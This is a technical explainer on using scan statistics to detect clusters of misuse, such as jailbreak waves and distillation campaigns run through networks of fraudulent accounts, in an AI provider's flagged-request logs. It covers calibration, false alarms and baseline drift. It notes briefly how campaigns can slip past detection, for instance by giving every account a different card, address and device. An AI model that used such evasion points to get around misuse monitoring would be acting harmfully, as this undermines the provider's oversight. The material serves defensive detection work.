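A provider should fix its topic tree before looking at the requests it wants to test. Suppose it builds a tree from this week's flagged requests and then scans the tree for a rise this week. The clustering algorithm will already have drawn nodes tightly around bunches of similar requests, including those that arose by chance. Simulated logs have their bunches in other places, where the tree's nodes fit them less well. The real log therefore tends to score higher than the simulated ones even when nothing has changed, and its p-value is too low. An analyst who picks five topics after seeing which ones are high makes the same mistake.

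Building a new tree for every simulated log would be impractical for the provider. A simulated log contains only counts, with no text to cluster, and at Clio's estimated rate, building 999 trees for a log of 100,000 conversations would cost nearly $49,000.

Shuffling dates avoids part of the problem. If the algorithm sees only the text of the requests, shuffling the dates doesn't change the tree, so the real and simulated logs can be compared fairly. This works as long as the requests are independent. If one user sends 40 nearly identical requests in an afternoon, the algorithm may put them in a separate node, and the scan will then find that all of the node's flags arrived on one day.

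It is safer to build the tree from older requests, freeze it and assign new requests to the existing nodes. This also keeps the counts comparable from week to week. Suppose "network security" normally receives 40 of the 2,000 flagged requests in a log. The provider reruns its clustering, and the node absorbs a neighbouring topic that receives 25. If the provider still uses the old expected count, the node has 65 flags against an expected 40, for an LLR of 6.7, even though users' behaviour hasn't changed. Renaming a topic can cause a similar error, because a program that matches topics by name will treat it as new, with no history and all its flags in the latest window.

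The disadvantage of a frozen tree is that it has no nodes for new kinds of misuse. New York had this problem with coronavirus variants. In October 2022 an update to the naming software reassigned some cases to a family of variants called BQ, and the scan signalled immediately. Greene and colleagues found that these variants had been in the city for more than a month under older names.

So a provider has to update its tree from time to time, and when it does, it should reclassify the old flagged requests along with the new ones. This requires the old text, so a provider that had saved only daily totals for each topic could not do it. Anthropic's two-year limit for flagged consumer chats leaves plenty of time.

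### Neighbourhoods of similar requests

Embeddings can also replace the map directly. Each request becomes a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and requests with similar meanings lie close together. The analyst can then form windows as Kulldorff did, using requests instead of counties.

Because these windows are overlapping neighbourhoods, they avoid the boundaries that a topic tree draws between topics. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations spread continuously through the embedding space instead of forming separate clumps, so any such boundary is partly arbitrary. If a campaign straddles one, the tree splits it between two nodes, much as daily totals split a burst that runs past midnight.

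The main difficulty is the amount of computation. A million requests form about 500 billion pairs, so calculating every distance is slow. A provider could instead choose 10,000 fixed centres and draw 20 neighbourhoods of different sizes around each, which gives 200,000 windows before time is added. The provider would also have to embed its old requests again whenever it changed the embedding model, because a new model puts every point in a different place.

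The provider's choice of what to embed affects which clusters the neighbourhoods miss. If it embeds the topic of each request, requests that use the same jailbreak for drugs, weapons and malware are scattered across the embedding space. Clio can instead summarise the user's style of prompting, which would bring those requests together but scatter requests on the same topic that are written in different styles.

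Round neighbourhoods also fit some clusters badly. If attackers gradually reword a prompt, the versions may form a long, thin trail. Allévius and Höhle describe a more flexible method for maps that tries every connected set of places near a centre. But this can mean checking up to 524,288 sets for a centre and its 19 nearest neighbours.

*Semantic Scan* (2016) applied scanning to streams of text but still used a map, because it looked for events concentrated in particular places.

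### Groups of linked accounts

Distillation campaigns often use networks of fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). Those accounts may have something in common, such as the payment methods that DeepSeek's accounts shared. The simplest windows each group all accounts that share one detail, such as a payment card or an internet address. The list of windows is short and quick to scan, but it separates accounts that the same person runs with different cards.

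The analyst can build a graph by linking any two accounts that share an attribute. If accounts A and B share a card, and B and C share an address, all three are connected even though A and C share no attribute. Any connected set of accounts could then be a window, but a large graph has far too many connected sets to check them all.

Abolhassani and Prates describe a shortcut developed for maps that could also work on accounts. The computer keeps just enough links to hold the graph together, preferring links between members with similar rates. It then removes each link in turn, scores the smaller of the two resulting pieces, and puts the link back. A connected graph of 1,000 accounts keeps 999 links, so there are only 999 windows to score. Because the rates determine which links remain, the computer has to choose the links again for each simulated log.

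This method often reports clusters that are too large, a problem known as the octopus effect. One remedy is to add a member only if it has at least two links to the cluster and raises the score.

Links can also connect thousands of strangers who share a university network or a VPN, a service that hides users' real internet addresses. If a careful operator uses a different card, address and device for every account, no window of linked accounts will contain the campaign.

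### Subsets of attribute values

Sometimes the analyst has no reason to think that the parts of a cluster are close or linked. For example, misuse might come from speakers of three unrelated languages. With 30 languages there are more than a billion possible subsets, but the computer scientist Daniel Neill found a way to identify the best one without checking them all.

The method, called fast subset scanning, ranks the languages by a priority such as observed flags divided by expected flags. Neill proved that for many scores, including Kulldorff's, the best subset always consists of the languages at the top of this ranking. The computer therefore checks only 30 subsets instead of a billion, starting with the top language, then the top two, then the top three and so on. Sorting the list takes most of the computing time, and *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection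 in Graphs* (2022) notes that sorting time grows only slightly faster than the length of the list.

The table shows an invented example with five languages. It uses the score for expected counts calculated from past data, which is c ln(c/E) − (c − E) when c is greater than E.

| Language added | Observed | Expected | Ratio | Total observed | Total expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 12 | 4 | 3.00 | 12 | 4 | 5.2 |
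| Polish | 18 | 10 | 1.80 | 30 | 14 | 6.9 |
| Korean | 11 | 10 | 1.10 | 41 | 24 | 5.0 |
| French | 19 | 20 | 0.95 | 60 | 44 | 2.6 |
| Swahili | 6 | 8 | 0.75 | 66 | 52 | 1.7 |

The best subset is Bengali and Polish, and the computer found it by checking 5 subsets instead of 31. The ranking works because any set that includes Korean but leaves out Polish can be matched or improved by either adding Polish or dropping Korean.

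Requests have several attributes, such as language, country, app and model. *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2018) shows how to find the best values of one attribute exactly while holding the others fixed. The search can then repeat this step for each attribute in turn until the score stops rising. It may stop at a combination that no change to a single attribute can improve, even though a better one exists, so analysts should repeat the search from several starting points.

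In this method, a window contains every combination of the chosen values, so a window that covers fabricated news in Bengali and drone software in Russian must also include news in Russian and drone software in Bengali. These extra combinations may be harmless and dilute the excess. The search can also add any value whose count happens to be slightly high, so the winning subset will often include a few values by chance.

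Researchers have also used subset scanning outside outbreak detection. *Post-discovery Analysis of Anomalous Subsets* (2021) cites a version that finds groups for which a classifier's predictions are biased. A provider could use it to check whether its misuse classifier flags too many harmless requests in certain languages, before treating those flags as a cluster of misuse.

### Crossing topics, accounts and times

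Some campaigns may stand out only when the analyst looks at one topic, one group of accounts and one period together. The R function *treespatial_scan* does a similar search on maps, covering every combination of a map zone and a tree branch. One dataset listed in CRAN's *Tree-Spatial Scan Statistic for Cluster Detection* has 92 Brazilian municipalities and a tree of 622 diagnosis codes, which makes 57,224 pairs even before the function groups municipalities into larger zones.

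A provider's search would be much larger. Suppose it has 5,000 topic nodes and 200 account groups, and considers the most recent 1 to 28 days. The number of windows is

5,000 × 200 × 28 = 28,000,000

This is more than 9,000 times as many windows as in New York's coronavirus search. With 999 simulations, the computer would have to calculate about 28 billion scores.

Most of those windows would contain no flagged requests, though, so the computer can skip them. Suppose each flagged request belongs to four nodes, from a narrow topic up to the top of the tree, and to three account groups. It can then fall in at most 4 × 3 × 28 = 336 windows. If the log has 2,000 flagged requests, at most 672,000 windows, or 2.4% of the total, contain any. Many of these are nearly identical, since a window covering the last eight days usually contains almost the same requests as one covering the last seven.

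## Do many overlapping windows cause false alarms?

Searching many overlapping windows does not raise a scan's false-positive rate if the null model is correct and nobody chose the windows after seeing the data. A search of 28 million windows then produces false alarms no more often than a search of ten. If the null model is wrong, the number of windows matters a great deal.

### One threshold for the highest score

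A scan with a false-positive rate of 5% raises an alarm when its highest score passes a threshold, t, that the highest score in an ordinary log passes 5% of the time. Whenever any window passes t, the highest-scoring window does too. For ordinary logs, therefore,

P(at least one window scores above t) = P(the highest score is above t) = 5%

This is true for any number of windows and any amount of overlap. Statisticians call it control of the family-wise error rate, because the 5% covers the whole family of tests instead of each test separately.

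Monte Carlo calibration finds t without working out how the windows overlap, because windows that share most of their requests get similar scores in the simulations, as they do in the real log.

A formula for t has to allow for the overlap explicitly. *Scan Statistics for Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes with Extreme-Value Calibration* (2026) derives one that does, but it relies on an approximation that suits short windows. Wider windows overlap more, and when the overlap is strong, the paper recommends calibrating by permutation, which shuffles the real data.

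Testing each window separately does not control the chance of at least one false alarm across all windows, which is why Openshaw's circles marked clusters even on random maps. Abolhassani and Prates describe the same problem in Choynowski's 1959 study of brain tumours, which tested each city on the map separately.

### The cost of a Bonferroni correction

The earlier example with 100 topics used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests. It keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% even when windows overlap, but it sets a higher threshold than necessary.

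Suppose a provider lists every window twice by mistake. The Bonferroni correction then divides the 5% by 200,000 instead of 100,000, so each window needs a higher score to raise an alarm. But the highest score stays the same in the real log and in every simulated one, so Monte Carlo calibration gives the same threshold. Nearly identical windows have nearly the same effect as duplicates.

The best of the 100,000 windows in the invented log has a Bonferroni p-value of 0.7. Simulations gave a p-value of 0.131, the value expected from about 20,000 independent windows.

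*Calibrating the scan statistic* (Walther and Perry, 2020) gives thresholds for a simpler case that shows how the gap grows. The data are a series of measurements with normally distributed noise, and every unbroken stretch is a window. A window's score is its excess in standard deviations. The table compares the paper's thresholds, for a false-positive rate of 10%, with the Bonferroni thresholds for the same windows. The last column is the number of independent tests that would need the same threshold as the scan.

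| Measurements | Windows | Scan threshold | Bonferroni threshold | Equivalent independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 4.14 | 5.07 | 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 4.71 | 5.88 | 85,000 |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 5.21 | 6.60 | 1.1 million |

A series ten times as long has a hundred times as many windows, but because the windows overlap, the equivalent number of independent tests grows only slightly faster than the length of the series. A Bonferroni correction that counts every window as a separate test is therefore stricter than necessary and misses more campaigns. With 10,000 measurements, a campaign that adds 5.5 standard deviations to its window pushes that window over the scan threshold 79% of the time, but over the Bonferroni threshold only 35% of the time.

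Extra windows can also have very little effect on a cluster's p-value on a real map. Abdurrob and Kulldorff (2016), in *SaTScan Tutorial #3*, scanned 72,296 cases of breast cancer in New York State. When they raised the maximum circle size from 10% of the population at risk to 25%, the p-value of one cluster rose only from 0.185 to 0.188.

### Where the false clusters fall

Family-wise control limits how often a scan raises a false alarm, but it doesn't spread those alarms evenly over the windows. Guttmann, Li and colleagues measured both the rate and the locations of false alarms in *Spatial heterogeneity of type I error for local cluster detection tests* (2014). They simulated 40,000 datasets of birth defects in the Auvergne region of France, divided into 221 areas with the same risk. Half of the datasets used the region's rate for all birth defects, 2.26% of births, and half used its rate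 for heart and circulatory defects, 0.48%.

Kulldorff's scan, set to a false-positive rate of 5%, found a false cluster in 5.11% of the first group and 5.06% of the second. Both figures are within sampling error of 5%, as expected for data simulated from the null model the scan assumes.

To see where the false clusters fell, Guttmann and colleagues gave each one a weight of one and divided it equally among the areas inside. If the clusters had fallen evenly, every area would have received 0.45% of the total weight. The actual shares ranged from about 0.1% to 0.9% for all birth defects, and to 1.0% for heart and circulatory defects. Areas in the middle of the region generally received the largest shares and those near the border the smallest, probably because circles can reach a middle area from every side, so it belongs to more of them.

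Guttmann and colleagues conclude that a cluster on the edge deserves careful attention because chance seldom produces one there. This is reasonable, but how much to trust an alarm also depends on how well the scan finds real clusters in that position. If it is bad at finding them on the edge, an alarm there may be no more trustworthy than one in the middle.

How an analyst divides up a map has a similar effect. Abolhassani and Prates cite work by Gangnon showing that cities, which contain many small areas, lie in many overlapping windows, while rural areas lie in few. The scan does not adjust for this difference. The equivalent in a usage log would be a topic tree with 500 narrow topics under "computer security" and 20 under "health". Computer security would probably receive more than its share of false alarms, even if the overall false alarm rate were exactly 5%. A provider could check for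 this by recording which window scores highest in each simulated log.

### Small windows raise the bar for large ones

A scan that uses one threshold for every window also favours some sizes of cluster over others. If a provider counts flagged requests on one topic every hour for 10,000 hours (about 14 months), the series contains 10,000 separate one-hour windows but only ten separate 1,000-hour windows. The short windows therefore have many more chances to reach a high score by luck.

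*Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (Walther, 2022) explains the effect with a rough calculation. A series of n hours has about n/w non-overlapping windows of w hours, and the highest of n/w independent normal scores is close to √(2 ln(n/w)). For the 10,000-hour series, this gives 4.3 for one-hour windows, 3.0 for 100-hour windows and 2.1 for 1,000-hour windows. Including overlapping windows of the same length raises the highest score only slightly, because their scores are correlated with those of the non-overlapping windows.

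The threshold of 4.71 is therefore mostly a result of short windows that score high by chance, but a six-week campaign has to pass it too. A provider can avoid this by setting a different threshold, or critical value, for each window size. The false-positive rate is still correct if the chance that at least one window passes the threshold for its size is 5%.

Lowering the thresholds for long windows can require only a small increase in those for short windows if the thresholds are chosen well, because there are so few independent long windows that they add little to the overall chance of a false alarm. An early method, by Dümbgen and Spokoiny, subtracts √(2 ln(en/w)) from each score before taking the maximum, where e is about 2.718. This lowers the thresholds for long windows too much. With 1,000 measurements, the threshold for the shortest window rises from 4.14 to 5.09.

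Walther and Perry propose three ways to get most of the benefit for long windows at a lower cost to short ones:

1. The adjusted scan subtracts √(2 ln[(en/w)(1 + ln w)²]) instead. The extra factor makes the thresholds for long windows slightly higher, which leaves room for lower thresholds on short ones. Simulation then calibrates the maximum of the reduced scores.
2. The blocked scan groups windows whose lengths are within a factor of two of each other. The shortest group gets the largest share of the false-positive rate, the next group half as much, the next a third as much, and so on. Simulation supplies the threshold that gives each group its share.
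3. The Bonferroni scan thins out the list by allowing windows to start and end only at certain points, which are further apart for longer windows. With few near-duplicates left, a Bonferroni correction within each group is no longer very wasteful, and the provider needs no simulations.

The comparison is based on the smallest rise that each method would detect 80% of the time, at a false-positive rate of 10%. These are the results for 10,000 measurements, converted to standard deviations.

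| Length of the rise | One threshold | Dümbgen and Spokoiny | Adjusted scan | Bonferroni scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The adjusted scan detects short rises almost as well as the ordinary scan, and long ones clearly better. If the invented topic normally receives 100 flagged requests an hour, a 1,000-hour campaign must add about 1,690 flags in total for the ordinary scan to detect it 80% of the time, but only about 1,450 for the adjusted scan to do so.

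In theory, a scan with suitable thresholds can do even better. *Exact Asymptotics for the Scan Statistic and Fast Alternatives* (Sharpnack and Arias-Castro, 2014) compares such a scan with an ideal one that is given the cluster's size in advance and has to find only its location. As the amount of data grows without limit, the two become equally powerful unless the cluster is very large. Walther and Perry warn against relying on results of this kind. They prove that, for short clusters, a threshold that counts as successful in the limit would still count as successful with 100 added to it, even though no real cluster would pass the higher threshold.

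These methods assume that scores behave like normal variables. Walther recommends converting Kulldorff's score to the square root of twice the LLR, so that an LLR of 9.4 becomes 4.3. Even then, thresholds for a series may be wrong for a map or a topic tree. *Data-driven inference for the spatial scan statistic* calculated separate thresholds for a map of Belo Horizonte, Brazil, according to how many areas the top cluster contained, and found that the threshold rose with the number of areas. A provider should therefore simulate thresholds for its own list of windows. The blocked scan is the easiest of the three methods to adapt because it doesn't require normal scores or windows along a line.

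### Reporting more than one cluster

So far, an alarm has meant that the best window passed the threshold, but often many windows pass it at once. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Using Gini coefficient to determining optimal cluster reporting sizes* that a scan will almost always find many very similar overlapping clusters. Counting them as separate findings would exaggerate the evidence.

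In an example using New York breast cancer data, Abdurrob and Kulldorff set SaTScan to report overlapping clusters, and it listed one near Rochester with four larger clusters around it. One of the four had 9,745 cases against an expected 8,822. However, most of those cases were in the Rochester cluster, and the rest of the larger cluster had 1,777 cases against an expected 1,733. The other three were similar, so all five clusters reflected essentially one excess.

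Siegmund, Zhang and Yakir, in *False discovery rate for scanning statistics*, suggest grouping neighbouring alarms and counting each group as a single discovery. Similarly, SaTScan can be set to report only clusters that do not overlap. It calls all but the most likely of these secondary clusters.

The program normally calculates the p-value of a secondary cluster by comparing its score with the highest score in each simulated dataset. A p-value of 0.03 then means that about 3% of ordinary datasets contain a window that scores at least as high, so the cluster would have raised an alarm even without the first one. The test is strict because it compares a second-best cluster with the best one in each simulation, so a high p-value is weak evidence that nothing unusual is happening there.

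A large first cluster makes the problem worse by raising the expected counts everywhere else. *Spatial Scan Statistics Adjusted for Multiple Clusters* (Zhang, Assunção and Kulldorff, 2010) shows this with 58,943 breast cancer deaths in the northeastern United States. The standard method found one significant cluster, stretching from New York City to Philadelphia. A cluster around Boston had 5,966 deaths against an expected 5,726, with a p-value of 0.40.

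They then deleted the first cluster from the map and scanned the rest. Without New York and Philadelphia, the overall death rate was lower, and Boston's expected count fell to 5,565. Boston's cluster of 5,966 deaths now had a p-value of 0.0001. They repeated the procedure until the best remaining cluster was no longer significant, and ended with six significant clusters instead of one. In a usage log, one very large distillation campaign could hide a smaller one in the same way.

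Deletion seems to keep the false alarm rate close to the chosen level. In simulations with one real cluster, scanning the rest of the map at the 5% level produced a false second cluster between 4.0% and 5.9% of the time. Deletion also found more real clusters than the standard method. In one setting with two real clusters of 16 counties each, it detected the second 84% of the time, compared with 44%. But Zhang and colleagues tested only maps without a time dimension, and they did not know whether deletion would work as well in a prospective scan.

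### Choices that the simulations leave out

The 5% covers only the search that the computer repeats in every simulation. If an analyst also searches by hand, the simulations don't account for it.

Suppose a scan of windows up to seven days long gives a p-value of 0.08. The analyst then tries maximums of 14 and 28 days and reports the lowest of the three p-values. An ordinary log has had three chances to produce an alarm, but each p-value accounts for only one. Abdurrob and Kulldorff say users should never run several analyses with different maximum sizes. If someone does, only the analysis with the largest maximum is valid, because it alone covers all the sizes the analyst searched.

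For analysts who care only about small clusters, SaTScan can search windows of every size but report only clusters below a chosen limit. Users can change this limit as often as they like. In the New York example, the p-value stayed at 0.188 when SaTScan scanned windows of up to 25% of the population but reported only clusters of up to 10%.

The same reasoning applies when the provider uses the data to set the window boundaries, for example by building a topic tree from the requests it wants to test. Epidemiologists have known this for decades. Rabinowitz cites Ederer, who looked for clusters by dividing the data into separate units and warned that researchers should choose those units without looking at the data.

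Running several scans can also raise the overall false-positive rate above 5%, even if the analyst planned each one properly. If one scan looks for unusually high rates and another for unusually low rates, each at 5%, their combined false-positive rate is close to 10%. A provider that scans separately by topic, by account group and by language could reach 15%.

Each of the three scans could be run at a 1.67% significance level, but this is another Bonferroni correction and loses power if the scans tend to find the same clusters. It is better to put all the windows on one list and calibrate the highest score across the whole list. The simulations then have to preserve the links between topics, accounts and languages. Shuffling the dates of whole requests does this, because each request keeps its topic, account and language.

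### A larger search makes model error worse

When the null model is wrong, some windows have expected counts that are too low, so they score too high even in ordinary traffic. A scan keeps the highest score, so it tends to select the windows where the model is most wrong. The more windows it searches, the more likely it is to include one with a large error.

Suppose a provider scans independent topics, each with an expected count of 400 flagged requests. The true averages differ from 400 by random errors with a standard deviation of 5%, or 20 requests. Chance variation in a count of 400 also has a standard deviation of 20, so the two are typically about the same size. The provider sets a threshold that would be correct for the number of topics if the expected counts were right.

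| Topics scanned | False-positive rate with the right baseline | False-positive rate with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 10 | 5% | 30% |
| 100 | 5% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 95% |

A baseline error that is tolerable when testing one topic makes a scan of 1,000 topics almost useless. Calibrating the maximum raises the threshold to allow for chance across 1,000 topics, but not for errors in each topic's baseline. Running more simulations would not help, because every simulation would use the same wrong baseline. A provider that doubts its baseline has good reason to scan fewer windows.

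*Improving Disease Risk Estimation in Small Areas* (2025) found this kind of failure in simulated disease data. In one scenario, the data contained real clusters, and the background risk also varied by place and time. SaTScan's null model did not include this variation, and most of the high-risk clusters it detected were false.

Large windows are especially vulnerable to errors in expected counts that all go in the same direction. A 5% error equals one standard deviation of chance variation when the expected count is 400, but ten when it is 40,000, because the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the expected count.

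Size-dependent thresholds can therefore make a scan more sensitive to a bad baseline, since they lower the threshold for large windows. In the hourly example, a 1,000-hour window has an expected count of 100,000 flagged requests. If ordinary traffic ran 1.5% above the baseline for those six weeks, the window would have about 1,500 extra flags. The adjusted scan would then raise a false alarm more than 80% of the time, more often than the ordinary scan.

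## What does repeating the scan every day do to the false-alarm rate?

To stop a campaign while it is still running, a provider has to repeat the scan as new requests arrive. With a 5% threshold, each scan has a 5% chance of a false alarm even if the null model is correct, so a daily scan raises about 18 false alarms a year, or one every 20 days on average.

### Scanning only up to the present

Kulldorff (2001) designed the prospective scan for disease registries, to detect new clusters quickly without raising too many false alarms. It considers only windows that reach the present. Excluding clusters that have already ended leaves fewer windows, so a current campaign needs a lower score to raise an alarm.

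Kulldorff also offered an adjustment for repeated scans. Normally, the computer records the highest score in each simulated dataset among windows that end today. The adjustment also includes windows that ended on any earlier day of surveillance. This raises the threshold, because the 5% chance of a false alarm now has to cover the whole history of scans. After years of surveillance the threshold can become very strict, so users can limit the adjustment to a fixed number of recent scans.

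### The recurrence interval

Many health departments leave the p-value unadjusted and convert it into a recurrence interval, the length of surveillance in which chance alone should produce one signal at least as strong. *Cluster Detection Mechanisms for Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, a systematic review, found that this was the most common threshold for methods that scan both space and time. The conversion is

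recurrence interval = days between scans / p-value

For a daily scan, a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a recurrence interval of 20 days, and a p-value of 0.01 to one of 100 days. The invented window with 70 flagged requests had a p-value of 0.131, so its recurrence interval would be less than eight days. With 999 simulations, the longest recurrence interval a daily scan can get from ranking is 1,000 days.

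*Simulation of Legionnaires' disease prospective spatiotemporal cluster detection* compared thresholds of 20, 100 and 365 days. It notes that some analysts use 20 days because it corresponds to the familiar 5%, although this ignores the fact that the scan is repeated daily. New York City's health department uses 100 days for its daily scans of reportable diseases. According to *Detection of Acute Hepatitis C Outbreaks in California Using SaTScan*, the department's guidance is to treat a signal as weak below 365 days, moderate from 365 days to five years, strong from five to ten years and very strong above ten years.

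A recurrence interval of 365 days means an average of one false alarm a year. If the days were independent, the chance of at least one such alarm in a year would be 63%, and some years would have two or three.

The average also applies to each data stream separately. Suppose a provider runs 38 daily scans, one for each kind of misuse. The expected number of false signals a year is

38 × 365 / threshold in days

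| Threshold | False signals a year from 38 scans |
|---|---|
| 20 days | 694 |
| 100 days | 139 |
| 365 days | 38 |

With 38 separate scans, a threshold that seems to allow one false alarm a year produces one about every ten days. Combining the scans into one, with a shared list of windows, would avoid this.

### Why false alarms come in runs

Successive scans use mostly the same data. A seven-day window that ends today shares six days with the one that ended yesterday, so a chance burst of flagged requests can raise an alarm several days in a row.

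Suppose one topic receives about 100 flagged requests a day, and the provider raises an alarm when the seven-day total reaches a level that ordinary traffic reaches on 1% of days. If today's total reaches that level, tomorrow's has about a 46% chance of reaching it too, because the two totals share six days of data. Without that overlap, the chance would be 1%. Alarms therefore come in runs that last nearly two days on average, and a new run begins about every 185 days, although the recurrence interval is 100 days. A full scan also uses shorter windows, which share less of their data from day to day, and often longer ones, which share more.

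*Development and Evaluation of Statewide Prospective Spatiotemporal Legionellosis Cluster Surveillance* describes how New Jersey's state health department investigated stronger signals at once and kept some weak ones under watch in later weekly scans. Watching a weak signal is a sensible way to save staff time, but a second alarm is weak confirmation if it rests on mostly the same data as the first. In the invented example, a provider that wants fresh evidence should count only the requests that arrived after the first alarm.

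### The case against the recurrence interval

Woodall, Marshall and colleagues (2008), in *On the use and evaluation of prospective scan methods for health‐related surveillance*, related prospective scans to the moving average chart, which factories use to monitor the average of the latest few measurements. They argued that the recurrence interval leaves out important aspects of how a surveillance method performs. One criticism was that dependence between successive scans doesn't affect the interval. The interval gives the expected number of alarms, which is the same whether the alarms are spread out or bunched together.

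In a doctoral thesis, *Sistemas Prospectivos para Vigilância Espaço-tempo*, Correa (2011) used a simulation to measure how repeated scanning affects false alarms. Correa generated 1,000 series of ordinary counts, each averaging three events per period. SaTScan analysed each series when it was 100 periods long, then again after each new period until it reached 400, making 301 scans per series. A p-value of 0.05 or less counted as an alarm.

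| Signal rule | Chance of an alarm at a given scan | Series with at least one alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective scan, repeated | about 5% | 18% |
| Prospective scan, unadjusted | about 5% | 90% |
| Prospective, adjusted for all earlier scans | 0–0.5% | 7% |
| Prospective, adjusted for the last 100 scans | 0–0.9% | 13% |

The first two rules have the same recurrence interval, 20 periods, so each should produce about 15 alarms per series. With the retrospective scan, all the alarms came from 18% of the series, an average of more than 80 each. The best window was usually an old one that stayed best for many scans, so its alarm continued throughout. With the unadjusted prospective scan, 90% of the series had alarms, about 17 each. One series in ten had none, compared with about one in five million if the 301 scans had been independent, so these alarms also came in runs.

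### Which rules the critics tested

Correa, Assunção and Costa (2014) went further than Woodall and colleagues. In *A critical look at prospective surveillance using a scan statistic*, they "strongly oppose" prospective use of the scan with the usual signal rules, for three reasons: the 5% level has no useful meaning, it is unrelated to the recurrence interval or the time until a false alarm, and the average time until a false alarm can be infinite. The thesis contains an earlier manuscript of the paper, which includes the simulations in the table.

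Kulldorff and Ken Kleinman replied in 2015, defending SaTScan's default rule, which doesn't adjust the p-value for earlier scans and reports a recurrence interval. They also argued that some of the criticism rested on a misunderstanding. The three prospective rules in the table behave so differently that the objections have to be judged separately for each rule.

For the unadjusted rule, the criticism of the 5% level is correct if 5% is taken as the chance of any false alarm during the whole period, which was 90% in the simulation. But a recurrence interval of 20 periods predicts an alarm at about 5% of scans, and the simulation matched that rate. A team that wanted fewer alarms could raise the recurrence-interval threshold to 365 periods.

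The rule that adjusts for the last 100 scans also worked roughly as designed. It spreads the 5% chance of a false alarm over 100 scans, so alarms should be much rarer than 5% at each scan, although Correa objects that they were. The 301 scans make about three blocks of 100, so about 14% of series should have an alarm, close to the 13% in the simulation.

Adjusting for all earlier scans is a bad rule for permanent surveillance. At the nth scan, the 5% is spread over n scans, so the latest scan gets only about 5%/n. A rough calculation that treats the scans as independent predicts alarms in 7% of series between the 100th scan and the 400th, which matches the simulation. For the first 20,000 scans it predicts 42%, and Correa found 38% in a test with 266 longer series. The shares shrink so fast that the average wait for a false alarm is infinite, as Correa and colleagues warned. The threshold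 also keeps rising for real campaigns, so a provider would detect misuse more slowly the longer it had been scanning.

The evidence that the recurrence interval is unrelated to the time until an alarm is weaker. In the longer series, Correa compared the number of scans before the first alarm with the recurrence interval of that alarm, using only the two adjusted rules. The recurrence interval came from the formula

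1 / (1 − (1 − p)^(1/A))

where p is the adjusted p-value and A is the number of scans it covers. When A was 100, the comparison showed no relationship. But the threshold determines how long a series usually waits for an alarm, whereas the recurrence interval of a particular alarm measures how far its score passed the threshold. There is little reason for the two to be related. When A covered all earlier scans, the two rose together, but the recurrence interval was far longer than the wait. The formula guarantees this, because at a p-value of 0.05 or less it gives at least 19.5 times A. Neither comparison tests whether an unadjusted recurrence interval predicts the average number of false alarms.

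The narrower objection by Woodall and colleagues still stands. The recurrence interval doesn't measure how unevenly false alarms arrive or how quickly the scan detects a real campaign. It is also only as accurate as the null model. Kleinman suggests in *Clustering Under the Null* that "no clusters" is the wrong null model when ordinary data always contain some. The simulations should reproduce the usual number and size of clusters, so that an alarm means a cluster is bigger than usual.

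*Assessing spatial variability in observed infectious disease spread* reports that researchers still disagree substantially about how to control false positives in repeated scans. It also cites a view, which it attributes to Mantel and others, that a test used for monitoring is a way to flag something that deserves attention, not a formal hypothesis test. This view suits a misuse team, for which an alarm starts an investigation.

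### Average run length

Engineers who monitor factories usually measure false alarms by the average run length, the average number of checks until the first alarm when nothing is wrong. They choose a target, such as one false alarm per 500 checks, then look for the method that meets the target and detects a real fault fastest.

If a daily scan has a fixed threshold and its results are independent from day to day, the average run length equals the recurrence interval. At a p-value threshold of 0.01, both are 100 days. When alarms bunch together, the average wait for the first one is longer, because several alarms share one cause. In the example with seven-day totals, the average wait would be closer to 200 days.

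Fraker's (2007) dissertation, *Evaluation of Scan Methods Used in the Monitoring of Public Health Surveillance Data*, disputed the common belief that the recurrence interval determines the average time to a signal. It treated each unbroken run of alarms as one signal event and introduced two measures, the average time between signal events and the average length of a signal event. In the seven-day example, a signal event occurs about every 185 days and lasts 1.9 days on average.

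A team with a fixed review budget should set its threshold with the recurrence interval, because its workload depends on how many alarms it receives, not only on when the first one arrives. The expected numbers of alarms from separate scans can also be added together, even if the scans are related, but average run lengths can't. If 38 scans each have an average run length of 365 days, the average wait for the first alarm from any of them could be about ten days if they are independent, or a year if they always alarm together. *Evaluation of multivariate surveillance* also recommends caution with the average run length when monitoring several streams.

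Suppose the team can review 120 false alarms a year from its 38 daily scans. The threshold should then be

38 × 365 / 120 = 116 days

The team can reduce its workload by reviewing consecutive alarms on the same topic as one case. With runs as long as those in the example, 120 alarms would make about 65 cases. The team could spend the time saved on real campaigns or lower the threshold to catch more of them.

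Even when the average alarm rate is correct, some weeks will have far more alarms than others, particularly if one change in traffic affects several topics at once. Allévius and Höhle warn that alarms are useless when they are too frequent to investigate properly. The team should therefore replay the scan on past logs before choosing a threshold, and count the cases in the busiest week as well as the yearly total.

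## What happens when the baseline drifts?

Replaying a scan on past logs is a good test only if future traffic behaves like past traffic, and often it doesn't. The baseline drifts when the traffic, the users or the classifier changes over time in a harmless way that makes the expected counts wrong. Some windows then contain more flagged requests than the baseline predicts, even though misuse hasn't changed.

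The effect of drift depends on how widely it spreads. Shared drift changes every count by about the same proportion. For example, *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) found that students used a study assistant called Syntea most on Tuesdays and least on Sundays. If all topics follow the same weekly pattern, it cancels out in Kulldorff's score, which compares the rate of flags inside a window with the rate outside. Local drift changes the counts for only some topics or users, and an analyst cannot tell it from a cluster of misuse using the counts alone.

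### How a small drift becomes a high score

Take a window with an expected count of b that makes up a small part of the log. A harmless change then raises its true average by a proportion d, so the window receives about b(1 + d) flagged requests. In Kulldorff's formula, the term for the rest of the log is then very close to −bd, the number of extra flags with a minus sign. The score is therefore

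LLR ≈ b(1 + d) ln(1 + d) − bd

When d is small, ln(1 + d) is close to d − d²/2, so (1 + d) ln(1 + d) is close to d + d²/2. Subtracting d leaves

LLR ≈ b d²/2

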